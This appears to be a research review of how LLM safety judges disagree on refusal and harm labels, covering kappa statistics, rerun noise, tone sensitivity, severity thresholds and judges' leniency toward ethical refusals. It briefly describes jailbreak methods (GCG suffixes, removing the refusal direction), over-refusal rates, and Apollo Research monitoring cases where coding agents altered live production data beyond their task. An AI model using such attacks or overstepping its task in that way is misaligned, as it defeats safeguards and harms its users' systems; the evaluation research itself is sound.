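Three judges (MiMo-V2-Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) labelled every output. Fleiss' kappa was about 0.98 for whether the model had refused. Only 6% to 7% of outputs were refusals, so the judges must have picked out nearly the same ones. Kappa was between 0.75 and 0.80 for whether the model had added a disclaimer. The researchers dropped a measure of whether the model had sanitised the text because the judges could not score it consistently. The judges agreed only coarsely on overall quality.

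Their disclaimer question is whether a warning is present. In the Canadian study, judges decided whether there were enough warnings, and alpha was 0.52 on violence and 0.13 on advice. The prompt gave judges no standard for how many warnings are enough, whereas they can find a warning just by reading the answer. The two studies used different judges and different answers, so this comparison is only suggestive.

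*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a much larger audit, found the same split between refusal and harm. It collected over 7.1 million answers from 21 open-weight models. Two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, gave these answers about 14.3 million labels of refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, and the kappa was 0.847. For Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark, the over-refusal rate was 8.61% under one judge and 8.71% under the other.

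The same two judges disagreed about harm. The rates of unsafe compliance with toxic requests that they assigned to models had a correlation of only 0.356. For the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the Llama judge's rate was 0.11% and the Qwen judge's was 1.12%. Many of these rates are close to zero, so a few labels can change a model's position, which may explain part of the low correlation. But Al Hasan and Biswas found that the disagreements were concentrated in answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a cautious preface, which are typical borderline answers.

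One author checked 50 disagreements to find out which judge was right, and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 cases and the Qwen judge in 41. These counts add up to 88, which is impossible if the judges gave opposite verdicts in all 50 cases. Either the sample included answers on which the judges agreed, or the comparison used finer labels than safe and unsafe. The check therefore gives little help in deciding which judge's rate to believe.

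Judges can disagree about refusal as much as about harm. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge five models' answers to harmful requests, some in English and some translated or reworded. GPT-4o, from a different developer, then judged 250 of the same answers. Kappa between the two judges was 0.67 for unsafe compliance and 0.65 for refusal. Agreement on refusal may have been no higher because the refusal question covered answers that deflected a request as well as those that declined it. "I can't help with that" is clearly a refusal, but judges can differ on whether a vague, general reply counts as deflecting.

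A human annotator also labelled 185 answers without seeing Claude's labels. Kappa between Claude and this person was 0.86 for unsafe compliance and 0.91 for refusal, and agreement on unsafe compliance stayed above 0.8 for Chinese and mixed Chinese-English answers. The human sample deliberately included extra unsafe answers, which tends to raise kappa, so the 0.86 is not directly comparable with the 0.67 between Claude and GPT-4o. Because of this, and because only one person labelled the sample, these results don't show that Claude agrees with people more than with GPT-4o.

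### Most of the disagreement falls on a few answers

GPT-4o and Claude agreed on 95.2% of Zhou and colleagues' unsafe-compliance labels and flagged 19 and 21 of the 250 answers respectively. These figures imply that both judges flagged the same 14 answers and that only one judge flagged another 12. The overall rates, 7.6% and 8.4%, are close, but an evaluator compiling a list of harmful answers to fix would get a different list from each judge.

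Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found the same pattern with more evaluators. They used 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark to attack two of Meta's older models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, in two ways. One attack, GCG, adds a string of optimised characters to the request. The other edits the model to remove the internal direction that produces refusals. Eight evaluators scored the same answers. One searched for refusal phrases and counted any answer without them as a success, three were dedicated classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different judge prompts. The first author also labelled all 1,040 GCG answers using a guideline written beforehand.

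All eight evaluators called 918 of the 1,040 answers harmless and 10 harmful, so they were unanimous on 89% of answers. Nearly all of the unanimous cases were refusals or failures. The evaluators split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the human annotator called harmful, the kind a safety test is meant to find.

The evaluators partly measured different things. A phrase search checks only whether the model refused. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to grade answers on the HarmBench set of harmful requests, judges whether the answer is a clear instance of the requested behaviour. Llama Guard 3 judges whether the text itself is unsafe. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the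 GPT-4o prompts treated it as parody. Under the human guideline, an answer about weapons or hacking counted as harmful if it gave steps, even steps that would not work, but fake news counted only if it could plausibly do harm.

Even with the same judge model, the four GPT-4o prompts also gave different results. A prompt that stated its criteria and asked for a yes or no matched the human labels most closely, with a kappa of 0.81. OpenAI's moderation tool had the lowest kappa of the eight evaluators, 0.21. It missed 35 of the 48 harmful answers, and 23 of those were responses to misinformation requests, which its categories don't cover. It also flagged 45 answers that the annotator had passed, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Those flags look like plain mistakes, so not every split among the 112 answers concerns a borderline case.

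The moderation tool's overall rate was nevertheless close to the human rate. It flagged 58 of 1,040 answers, or 5.6%, against a human rate of 4.6%. The annotator considered only 13 of those 58 answers harmful. The rates were close because the tool's misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, so similar harmful-answer rates are weak evidence that two judges agree.

Classifiers designed for different purposes can diverge even further. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared four classifiers on several benchmarks and found that most pairs had a kappa below 0.20, and the highest was 0.384. On HarmBench, Google's Perspective API and a classifier built on the Longformer model had a kappa of 0.001. Perspective scores how toxic a text sounds, so it might well pass polite instructions for something dangerous, which would explain the near-zero kappa.

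How much two judges disagree also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Beyond Creed* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 used the same prompt to grade three model families' answers to HarmBench requests. Kappa was 0.81 on answers from Llama, 0.72 on Gemma and 0.58 on Qwen. The prompt included a borderline label, and overall kappa was 0.64 with that label, compared with 0.71 for a two-way version. A borderline label shows which answers a judge finds uncertain, but the judges then have to agree on which answers are borderline.

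### Hate speech shows how the target changes the verdict

Judges can also disagree about the same words when only the target changes. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested this in *Model-Dependent Moderation* with 958,500 hostile sentences built from templates. Each sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, one of 55 hateful phrases and, in most cases, a call to exclude or hurt the group. Every group appeared with every phrase, so differences between groups can't come from some groups being paired with worse insults.

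Seven systems scored each sentence from 0 to 1 for hate speech. Two were moderation tools from OpenAI and Mistral, four were general models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and one was Google's Perspective API. Their average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation tool. The researchers left any definition of hate speech out of the general models' prompts to see each model's own. The table compares average scores for two target groups from six of the systems.

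| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation tool | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's moderation tool was the most lenient of the six about "woke people" and the second strictest about Christians. The strictness of GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, differed much less between the two groups. Most platforms' rules protect religion, while political outlook is often unprotected, so one plausible explanation is that the moderation tool's training followed that distinction more closely than GPT-4o's did. The researchers can't confirm this from scores alone.

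The seven systems agreed most about the worst slurs. The standard deviation of their scores was between 0.09 and 0.12 for three of these slurs, but above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Average scores were higher for hostile sentences about sexual orientation (0.822) or race (0.786) than for those about interest groups such as animal rights activists (0.500), even though the insults were the same.

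Two systems can score a sentence differently and still give it the same label, because each has its own cutoff. Fasching and Lelkes estimated that OpenAI's tool flags a sentence at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that both scored 0.5. The general models' cutoffs also varied by group. Claude and GPT-4o flagged almost every sentence containing certain slurs, whatever score they gave it.

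Some of the widest disagreements were over test sentences of the form "All [group] are great people", where some of the group names were slurs. For sentences with slurs against Black people, Claude gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. For praise of "alt-right members", Mistral's tool averaged 0.957 and GPT-4o averaged 0.000. A system has to weigh the slur or the disliked group against the kind sentiment, and there is no obviously correct way to do this.

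The sentences are artificial, and the systems date from 2024 and early 2025. The systems label what people post, which differs slightly from grading an assistant's answer. Mistral Large often declined to score sentences with slurs, so its averages leave out some of the hardest cases.

Such systems can also agree because they share a fault. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services shared a tendency to treat sentences containing words like "gay" as hate speech. They also often missed hate speech against disabled, Asian and Latinx people. An evaluator who compared the services only with each other would not have noticed either problem.

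### What disagreement does to the harmful-answer rate

A developer or a regulator usually sees only the final rate, but Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, lets readers work out what different judges would have reported for the same answers. Gao took 596 answers from the set used to validate the HarmBench classifier. Three people had labelled each answer, and the majority label served as the reference. Gao ran the HarmBench classifier and three small general models, each with a short prompt that asked whether the answer complied with the harmful request.

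Gao reports precision and recall. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. Together with the true share of harmful answers, they determine the rate:

harmful-answer rate = true share × recall / precision

The share of answers a judge flags as harmful equals the truly harmful share times the judge's recall, divided by its precision. Gao's counts imply that about 270 of the 596 answers, or 45.3%, were truly harmful. The HarmBench classifier has a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so its flagged share is 0.453 × 0.974 / 0.835, or 52.8%.

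| Judge | Precision | Recall | Harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same answers would have given a rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. All four judges have a precision above 0.8, and Qwen2.5-7B could look like the best of them in a paper that reported only precision, but it caught only 47 of about 270 harmful answers. Accuracy would not have identified the weakest judge very clearly either. Qwen2.5-3B was right on 57% of answers, and a judge that called everything harmless would have been right on 55%.

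The choice of judges accounts for much of this range. The three general models are small, and Gao did not adjust the prompt to suit them, so the wording may explain some of the harm they missed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would presumably do much better, given its agreement with Zhou and colleagues' annotator. Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are among the newest judges in these studies, but more capable models have since come out, and none of the studies tested whether the latest models agree more closely on borderline answers. The kappas of 0.67 and 0.71 between Sonnet 4.6 and judges from other developers suggest that better models alone had not eliminated this disagreement by early 2026.

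The HarmBench classifier had an advantage in Gao's test because the answers came from the set its creators had assembled to check it. It did worse on Wan and colleagues' answers, catching 27 of the 48 that the annotator called harmful, a recall of 56% compared with 97% in Gao's test. Its precision was about the same in both, at 82% and 84%. Most of the Llama 3 answers it missed responded to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. An evaluator who used Gao's recall to correct the classifier's rate on the new answers would have concluded that it missed almost none of the harmful ones.

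These uneven misses also changed a comparison between assistants. Under GCG, the human annotator found Llama 2 and Llama 3 about equally vulnerable, with harmful-answer rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, making Llama 3 look safer, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, making Llama 2 look safer. After Wan and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, the HarmBench difference was not statistically significant and the OpenAI difference narrowly was. Six of the eight evaluators put the two models within a percentage point of each other, as the annotator did.

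Evaluators can also change the harmful rate without changing the judge, by moving the cutoff for what counts as harmful. One of the GPT-4o prompts asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 and above as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. With another prompt, which used a scale from 0 to 10, the rate hardly changed when the researchers moved the cutoff, because GPT-4o rated most answers at one end or the other.

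All eight evaluators scored editing out the refusal direction higher than GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The evaluators could reliably separate a strong attack from a weak one, but could not reliably rank two models within a few points of each other.

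## Is the disagreement random error or a difference in standards?

Two judges can give the same answer different labels for at least three reasons, each of which has its own test. A judge may return a different label when it runs again on identical input, which is rerun noise. Its label may depend on the tone or phrasing of the answer, or on the phrasing of its own prompt, even when the content is the same. Or the two judges may have different severity thresholds, in which case rerunning them will not remove the disagreement.

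| Source of a changed label | Test | Does averaging reruns remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun noise | Repeat the same call many times | Yes |
| Sensitivity to wording or style | Rewrite the answer or the judge's prompt and keep the meaning | No |
| Different severity thresholds | Compare the judges' average severity over many answers | No |

### What averaging can and cannot remove

The threshold model shows why reruns reduce random error but don't resolve a difference in standards. Suppose two judges, each with a discrimination of 10, label an answer of severity 0.4. The strict judge, with a threshold of 0.35, flags the answer on 62% of runs, and the lenient judge, with a threshold of 0.75, flags it on 3%. Because of random error, two runs of the strict judge disagree 47% of the time. The strict and lenient judges agree 38% of the time when each is run once. If an evaluator instead runs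 each judge 101 times and takes the majority label, the two judges almost always disagree, because the strict judge almost always flags the answer and the lenient judge almost never does.

Testing more answers has the same limit. Leaving out some smaller terms, the error in a benchmark score is:

error variance ≈ (variance between judges / number of judges) + (variance between labels / number of answers)

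The first term reflects how far judges' overall rates differ. The second covers rerun noise and chance variation in which answers are in the test. Suppose judges' harmful-answer rates typically lie 10 percentage points from their common average, and single labels have a standard deviation of 40 points, as they would at a rate of 20%. With one judge and 1,000 answers, the typical error is √(10² + 40²/1,000), or 10.1 points. With 10,000 answers, it is 10.0. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which works out how large such benchmarks need to be, also makes the point that collecting more items cannot reduce the error from disagreement between judges.

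### Rerun noise is large for borderline answers and small for overall scores

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, checked aisev, an open-source safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool calls its judge without setting the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, so the provider's default of 1.0 applies. Answers near the pass/fail boundary changed label between identical runs, and for the least stable items, disagreement over 20 runs reached about 50%.

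A judge model can change its label for the same item between calls even at a temperature of 0. Many evaluators assume this setting makes a judge repeatable, because the model should then always choose the most probable word. Tamba tested this in 690 calls under seven conditions, across two providers and three tiers of model. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the changes, but one or two of the seven items still changed label, even when the model had only one candidate word at each step. All seven items were borderline, so labels across a whole test would probably change much less often.

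Newer models may not allow temperature 0. Anthropic has withdrawn the setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, according to Tamba, and the GPT-5 models in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) accept no temperature below 1. In that study, models graded the same coursework from 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, which can run at temperature 0, never changed the confidence labels it gave its marks, while GPT-5 changed 7.9% of its labels and GPT-5-mini changed 9.7%.

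The variation that remains at temperature 0 arises partly because a provider processes many users' requests together, and the make-up of each batch slightly changes the rounding in the arithmetic. *Exact on Paper* (2026) measured the effect on a model's answers, which a fixed program marked. Restarting the same server changed 24.56% of the generated texts and 1.38% of the marks. With a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch, restarts changed nothing. An evaluator who runs an open-weight judge on their own machines could therefore remove this noise, but someone who pays for access to a commercial model usually can't.

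In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judges from five model families which of two answers was safer, for 2,303 pairs, with the temperature at 0. Between runs, Mixtral 8x7B changed none of its verdicts, GPT-4o changed 3.1% and GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7%. They attribute these changes to tiny rounding differences, which change a verdict only when the judge was nearly undecided. Win rates moved by at most 0.6 percentage points for any judge, because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

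Random error can also make single ratings vary without changing how well their averages rank the answers. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge rated 30 answers for flattery five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of repeated ratings rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, but ranking the answers by average rating matched their intended order equally well at all three temperatures. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) collected 50 ratings of each answer from two small OpenAI models, and measurement error made up 42% of the variance in single ratings for GPT-4o-mini and 23% for GPT-4.1-mini. Both studies rated qualities other than safety.

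### Tone and wording can change a verdict by themselves

The effect of wording is harder to spot, because a judge that reacts to tone reacts the same way every time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this by pairing each answer with a copy of itself that had one superficial change. The harmful content was the same, so the right verdict was a tie. When the copy had an apologetic opening, nine of the 11 judges favoured it. For GPT-4 Turbo, the copy's wins exceeded its losses by 97 percentage points. For Command R, its losses exceeded its wins by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

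A second test was closer to normal use. The researchers compared answers from two different assistants, then made the same change to all of one assistant's answers and measured how far its win rate moved. Apologetic phrasing moved it by up to 15 points, while longer phrasing moved it by less than 2.5 points for every judge. Earlier studies had found that judges like long answers, but the longer answers in those studies could also have contained more information. In this test, the researchers told a model to lengthen each answer without adding anything new.

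A 15-point shift can change which of two similar assistants looks safer. The shift is an error under almost any policy, since an apology before harmful content doesn't make the content less harmful. From the scores alone, though, it can look like a difference in standards. GPT-4 Turbo and Command R would disagree consistently about an assistant that often apologizes, and an evaluator who compared only the two judges' average severity might conclude that GPT-4 Turbo had the more lenient policy.

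A judge's agreement with people doesn't reliably show how much tone affects its verdicts. The judges matched the majority vote of trained annotators in 62% to 71% of pairs. Llama 3 70B agreed most often, at 71%, yet it favoured apologetic copies by 66 points. Command R Plus, the judge least affected by tone, was one of the two that agreed least often, at 62%.

The remaining 29% to 38% of pairs are difficult to interpret. Some of the disagreement is surely error. For child sexual abuse material, two specialist annotators agreed with each other 97% of the time, while the best judge matched the human verdict on 78% of pairs. But the annotators had studied a detailed rubric, while the judges had a short instruction and two examples. The researchers also encouraged annotators to pick the better of two equally safe answers, but told judges to declare a tie. Even a judge with exactly the annotators'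 view of harm would have disagreed with them on some of those pairs.

The wording of the judge's prompt also affects its labels. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B as a judge with three versions of one prompt on about 2.46 million outputs. All three versions gave the same label for 75.1% of outputs, with an average kappa of 0.747. Agreement fell to 48.3% for answers that steered the user towards something safer, a less clear-cut category than plain compliance. Some of these labels would presumably have changed on a rerun with the same prompt. Larger judges may be steadier, although the most self-consistent judge in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* had an alpha of only 0.65 across reworded advice.

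### Some judges are consistently stricter than others

To measure a stable difference in thresholds, an evaluator needs every judge to score the same answers, with enough answers for the noise to average out. If one judge still scores higher, it is stricter on that set. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a more formal version of this test to hate speech, using a model from educational testing that places every comment, question and rater on one scale. In terms of the threshold model, each rater has their own threshold t, and all raters share the same discrimination a. A poor fit, where one threshold can't predict a judge's labels, may mean that the judge is erratic, or that it is strict about some subjects and relaxed about others.

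Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives the most direct evidence on recent models. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, inserted failures such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions into real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Sixteen models then rated 2,904 sessions from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophe), using a written rubric for each type of failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high ratings, and the Claude models gave lower ones on average.

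In one session, an agent was supposed to fix a bug and write tests, but it also ran a full production process and changed live data in ways that were hard to undo. Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but rated it 2 because no damage had resulted. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 rated it 5, GPT-5.5 rated it 7, and the reference rating was 8. The judges mostly agreed on what had happened but differed on whether a lucky outcome should count as an excuse. This is a difference in standards, and reasonable people could take either side. Ratings also differed for a session in which an agent saved a website token that is public by design. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated this 1, Sonnet 4.6 rated it 2, GPT-5.5 rated it 7, and the reference rating was 2.

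Apollo Research found that averaging repeated ratings from one model brought most models barely any closer to the reference ratings, while averaging different models did more. The gaps between rating and reference also correlated within model families, at up to 0.78 between Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Random noise in two separate models would not produce such correlations, so much of the gap must be systematic. The reference ratings came from a pipeline of other language models, which the researchers adjusted until it matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases. The reference can't establish which family is right, but the differences between families don't depend on it.

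However, a judge's strictness can vary with what it is scoring. Apollo Research found that a model can rate minor failures too high and serious ones too low, and Sunkavalli found that a judge's strictness depended on the essay's quality. Judges still differed far more than people did in Sunkavalli's audit. On a second set of essays, the average strictness of two trained human markers differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, compared with 15% to 33% for the judge models. Human markers train together on a shared standard, so the small difference between them suggests that such wide differences aren't inherent to the task.

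### How much the model, the prompt and the scale each matter

An evaluator has to rule out the prompt and the rating scale before attributing strict scores to the judge model. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) varied all three, combining ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four scales into 120 judge designs. Each design rated the toxicity of 521 sentences written by Grok 4.1, and 15 people rated each sentence from 1 to 7. The researchers converted every rating to the 1 to 7 scale and measured how much a design's average rating moved when they changed only one choice.

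| Design choice | Average shift, all four scales | Average shift without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Prompt detail | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Model | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The choice of rating scale had the largest effect, but only because of the scale from −3 to 3. On that scale, judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because its midpoint, 0, reads as "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic". With that scale excluded, the choice of judge model had the largest effect. Each model also tended to err in the same direction, too high or too low, on toxicity and on a separate test of sentiment. Qwen 3.8 27B missed the human average by 0.23 points whether or not that scale was included, so its bias seems to come from the model itself. The figures are average shifts, so they can't be summed or read as shares of the variance. Any two of the 120 designs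 differed by 0.22 points on average, and the most extreme pair differed by 1.08.

These shifts are small. The toxicity judges differed from the human average by 0.16 points overall, and their ratings agreed closely with one another (alpha 0.96). But the typical error on an individual sentence was 0.61 points, nearly four times the average bias. A fixed difference in severity therefore explains only a small part of the gap between a judge and people on a given sentence. Some of the rest is rounding, because the judges gave whole numbers on three of the four scales and the human averages were fractions. The researchers left out the most toxic sentences to protect the raters, and short sentences are easier to judge than long answers from an assistant.

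In a separate test, the same ten models checked answers to 600 hard exam questions against the correct solution. More detailed prompts barely changed their accuracy, which was 96.6% with the shortest prompt and 96.0% with the longest. But wrong answers that the judge had passed made up 81.3% of the mistakes with the shortest prompt and only 52.4% with the longest. Longer prompts made the judges stricter, much as a lower threshold does in the threshold model. An evaluator who compares a judge with a long prompt to another judge with a short one could mistake this effect for a difference between the models' safety policies.

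### When moving the threshold doesn't help

If two judges differ only in strictness, adjusting their cutoffs should make them agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, tested whether adjusting the cutoff would make judges that disagreed with people agree with them. It covers answers from four open-weight models to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, some plain and some adversarial. People labelled 6,642 of the answers on a five-point scale, where 3 and above counted as harmful. The paper compared these labels with the judgments of four specialised safety judges, Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

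On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would give 50%, the paper gives average accuracy as both 53% and 57%. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answers. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for answers from Gemma 27B. The same classifier caught 97% of harmful answers in Gao's test, which used the kind of answers that the classifier's creators had checked it on.

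The researchers then varied the cutoff and measured AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful answer above a randomly chosen harmless one. A judge that is merely too strict can have an AUROC near 1, and moving its cutoff would fix the problem. For answers from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the type of attack, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In the threshold model, this means the judge's discrimination was too low for any cutoff to work well.

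The phrase "coin flip" overstates how badly judges do in general. To save labour, the researchers first ran another automatic judge and asked people to label only the answers it flagged, which removed most clear refusals and other easy cases. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. The results therefore describe how judges do on answers that one judge had already flagged, and their accuracy on an ordinary mixture of answers would be higher. Because nobody labelled the answers that this judge had passed, the study can't show how many harmful answers judges miss.

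Part of the apparent error could also come from a different definition of harm. The annotators counted an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work. A judge that looks for usable help would disagree with them even if it made no errors. This difference in definition could produce an AUROC near 0.5, which a different threshold can't.

The study also found mistakes that the judges shared, which comparing them with each other would not reveal. On some types of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the two figures would have been about the same.

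### How much is policy and how much is error

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) comes closest among published work to separating random error from differences in standards. It breaks down the variance in an average safety score on AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Differences between judges' overall averages accounted for 43.8% of the variance, judges' disagreements about particular answers for 16.7%, and prompts affecting some judges more than others for 12.4%. Differences between answers in the same harm category accounted for 20.8%. Rerun noise was large for single items but contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the average score, because it averages out over many answers.

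Rerun noise is therefore a minor part of the disagreement over a harmful-answer rate. If two judges' rates on the same thousand answers differ by 10 points, almost all of the gap is likely to persist on a rerun. Noise matters much more for single borderline answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's exam test allows a rough estimate for the 47 questions that most divided the judges. Changing the model changed 36.5% of verdicts, and changing the prompt changed 17.5%. Changing only how long the model reasoned changed 13.5%, though it had no consistent effect on accuracy or strictness. If the changes from reasoning length were mostly noise, noise would explain perhaps a third of the disagreement between models on hard cases. The questions were not about safety, so the proportion could easily be different for safety judgments.

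The 43.8% is the best available estimate of the share of disagreement that comes from stable differences in strictness. It is an upper limit on the share that comes from differences in policy, at least for the part that shows up in averages, because a judge that keeps missing one kind of harm also has a stable average. OpenAI's moderation tool did this with misinformation in Wan and colleagues' test, and we can't tell from an average alone whether such an omission is deliberate or a blind spot. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses of AI, scores varied two to four times as much between three judges as between ten runs of one judge. This supports a systematic cause but doesn't show whether it is a standard or a mistake.

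The 16.7% from disagreements about particular answers could come from random error or a difference in standards. For example, a judge may be strict about medical advice, or it may have misread one answer. An evaluator could tell which by testing the judge on new answers about the same subject. If the judge is strict about those too, the disagreement reflects its standard. If not, the original label was probably an error.

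The studies are least informative about answers on which reasonable policies differ. None of them scored such answers against several written policies and measured how much of the disagreement each policy explained. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant could have tested part of this by giving their judges the annotators' rubric. If agreement had then risen well above 71%, much of the gap would have been a difference in standards. Otherwise, the result would have been ambiguous, because Alloula and colleagues found that judges often keep their own standards when given new ones.

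## Do safety-trained judges favour refusals and caution?

Neither people nor judge models like refusals much, but in the main study of the question, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B treated refusals on ethical grounds much more leniently than users did. This doesn't establish that judges favour caution in general, because the study is from 2025 and used judges from 2024, and other work shows judges missing harm that people catch.

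### How users and judges rate refusals

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two assistants and pick the better answer or declare a tie. Pasch kept only the 49,938 comparisons with a single question, because longer conversations can include attempts to get round an assistant's safeguards.

A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers then sorted nearly 100,000 answers by type. It found 2,655 ethical refusals, where the assistant declined because the request was harmful, illegal or inappropriate, and 3,202 technical refusals, where the assistant declined because it lacked something, such as access to current news. The classifier was 88% accurate, so some refusals are probably in the wrong group, which would tend to blur any difference between the two.

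GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same pairs, using the standard comparison prompt from Zheng and colleagues. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of wins, losses and ties.

| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |

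Ethical refusals won 8% of comparisons judged by users, 31% of those judged by GPT-4o and 27% of those judged by Llama. They still lost more often than they won with both model judges.

The raw rates depend partly on the answer each refusal was compared with, which may well be another refusal. Pasch therefore estimated how much each kind of refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, controlling for the opposing answer's type and the answer's own length and similarity to the question.

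| Loss in win rate (percentage points) | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | 32 | 12 | 23 |
| Technical refusal | 20 | 20 | 29 |

Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges, GPT-4o and Llama, penalised technical refusals more. GPT-4o penalised technical refusals almost exactly as much as users did, and Llama penalised them more heavily. Pasch calls the judges' leniency towards ethical refusals "moderation bias".

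This leniency didn't extend to answers that raised an ethical concern but still helped with at least part of the request. These lost 6 points with users, 5 with GPT-4o and 11 with Llama.

### Why the reason for a refusal matters

A judge could be lenient towards refusals because of their style. Refusals are often confident and impersonal, and earlier work suggests that judges favour that tone. Many also begin with an apology, which most of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges favoured even when the rest of the answer was the same. If style were the whole explanation, technical refusals such as "I'm sorry, I don't have access to real-time data" should have benefited too, because they share most of these features with safety refusals such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with something harmful."

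Only the refusals that cited harm or ethics gained, which suggests that the judges were responding to the reason given for refusing. Pasch proposes that developers train their models to avoid unsafe content, so a model acting as judge treats a principled refusal as good behaviour. Pasch could not observe the training and presents the results as consistent with this explanation, but not as proof of it.

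The contrast has a weakness, because ethical refusals mostly follow requests about sensitive subjects, while technical refusals mostly follow requests for things like live information. When one assistant refuses to write a cruel joke and the other writes it, a judge may prefer the refusal because it rates the joke as harmful. That preference would be weak evidence of how the judge values refusals in themselves. Pasch did not sort the requests by whether they deserved a refusal.

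### Ties, length, users and the age of the judges

Much of the gap in wins comes from how often each evaluator declares a tie. Users and GPT-4o gave ethical refusals almost the same loss rate, 51% and 50%, so GPT-4o's extra wins match the comparisons that users called ties. Judges seldom declare ties, even on ordinary answers.

Counting a tie as half a win removes this problem, because a judge then gets the same score whether it declares ties or breaks them at random. On this measure, ethical refusals score 28.5% with users, 40.5% with GPT-4o and 34.5% with Llama. The gap with users falls from 23 points to 12 for GPT-4o and from 19 to 6 for Llama. Technical refusals score 35.5% with users, 34% with GPT-4o and 28.5% with Llama, so neither judge is lenient towards them. The judges still treat the two kinds of refusal differently, although the headline comparison of 8% with 31% exaggerates the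 difference.

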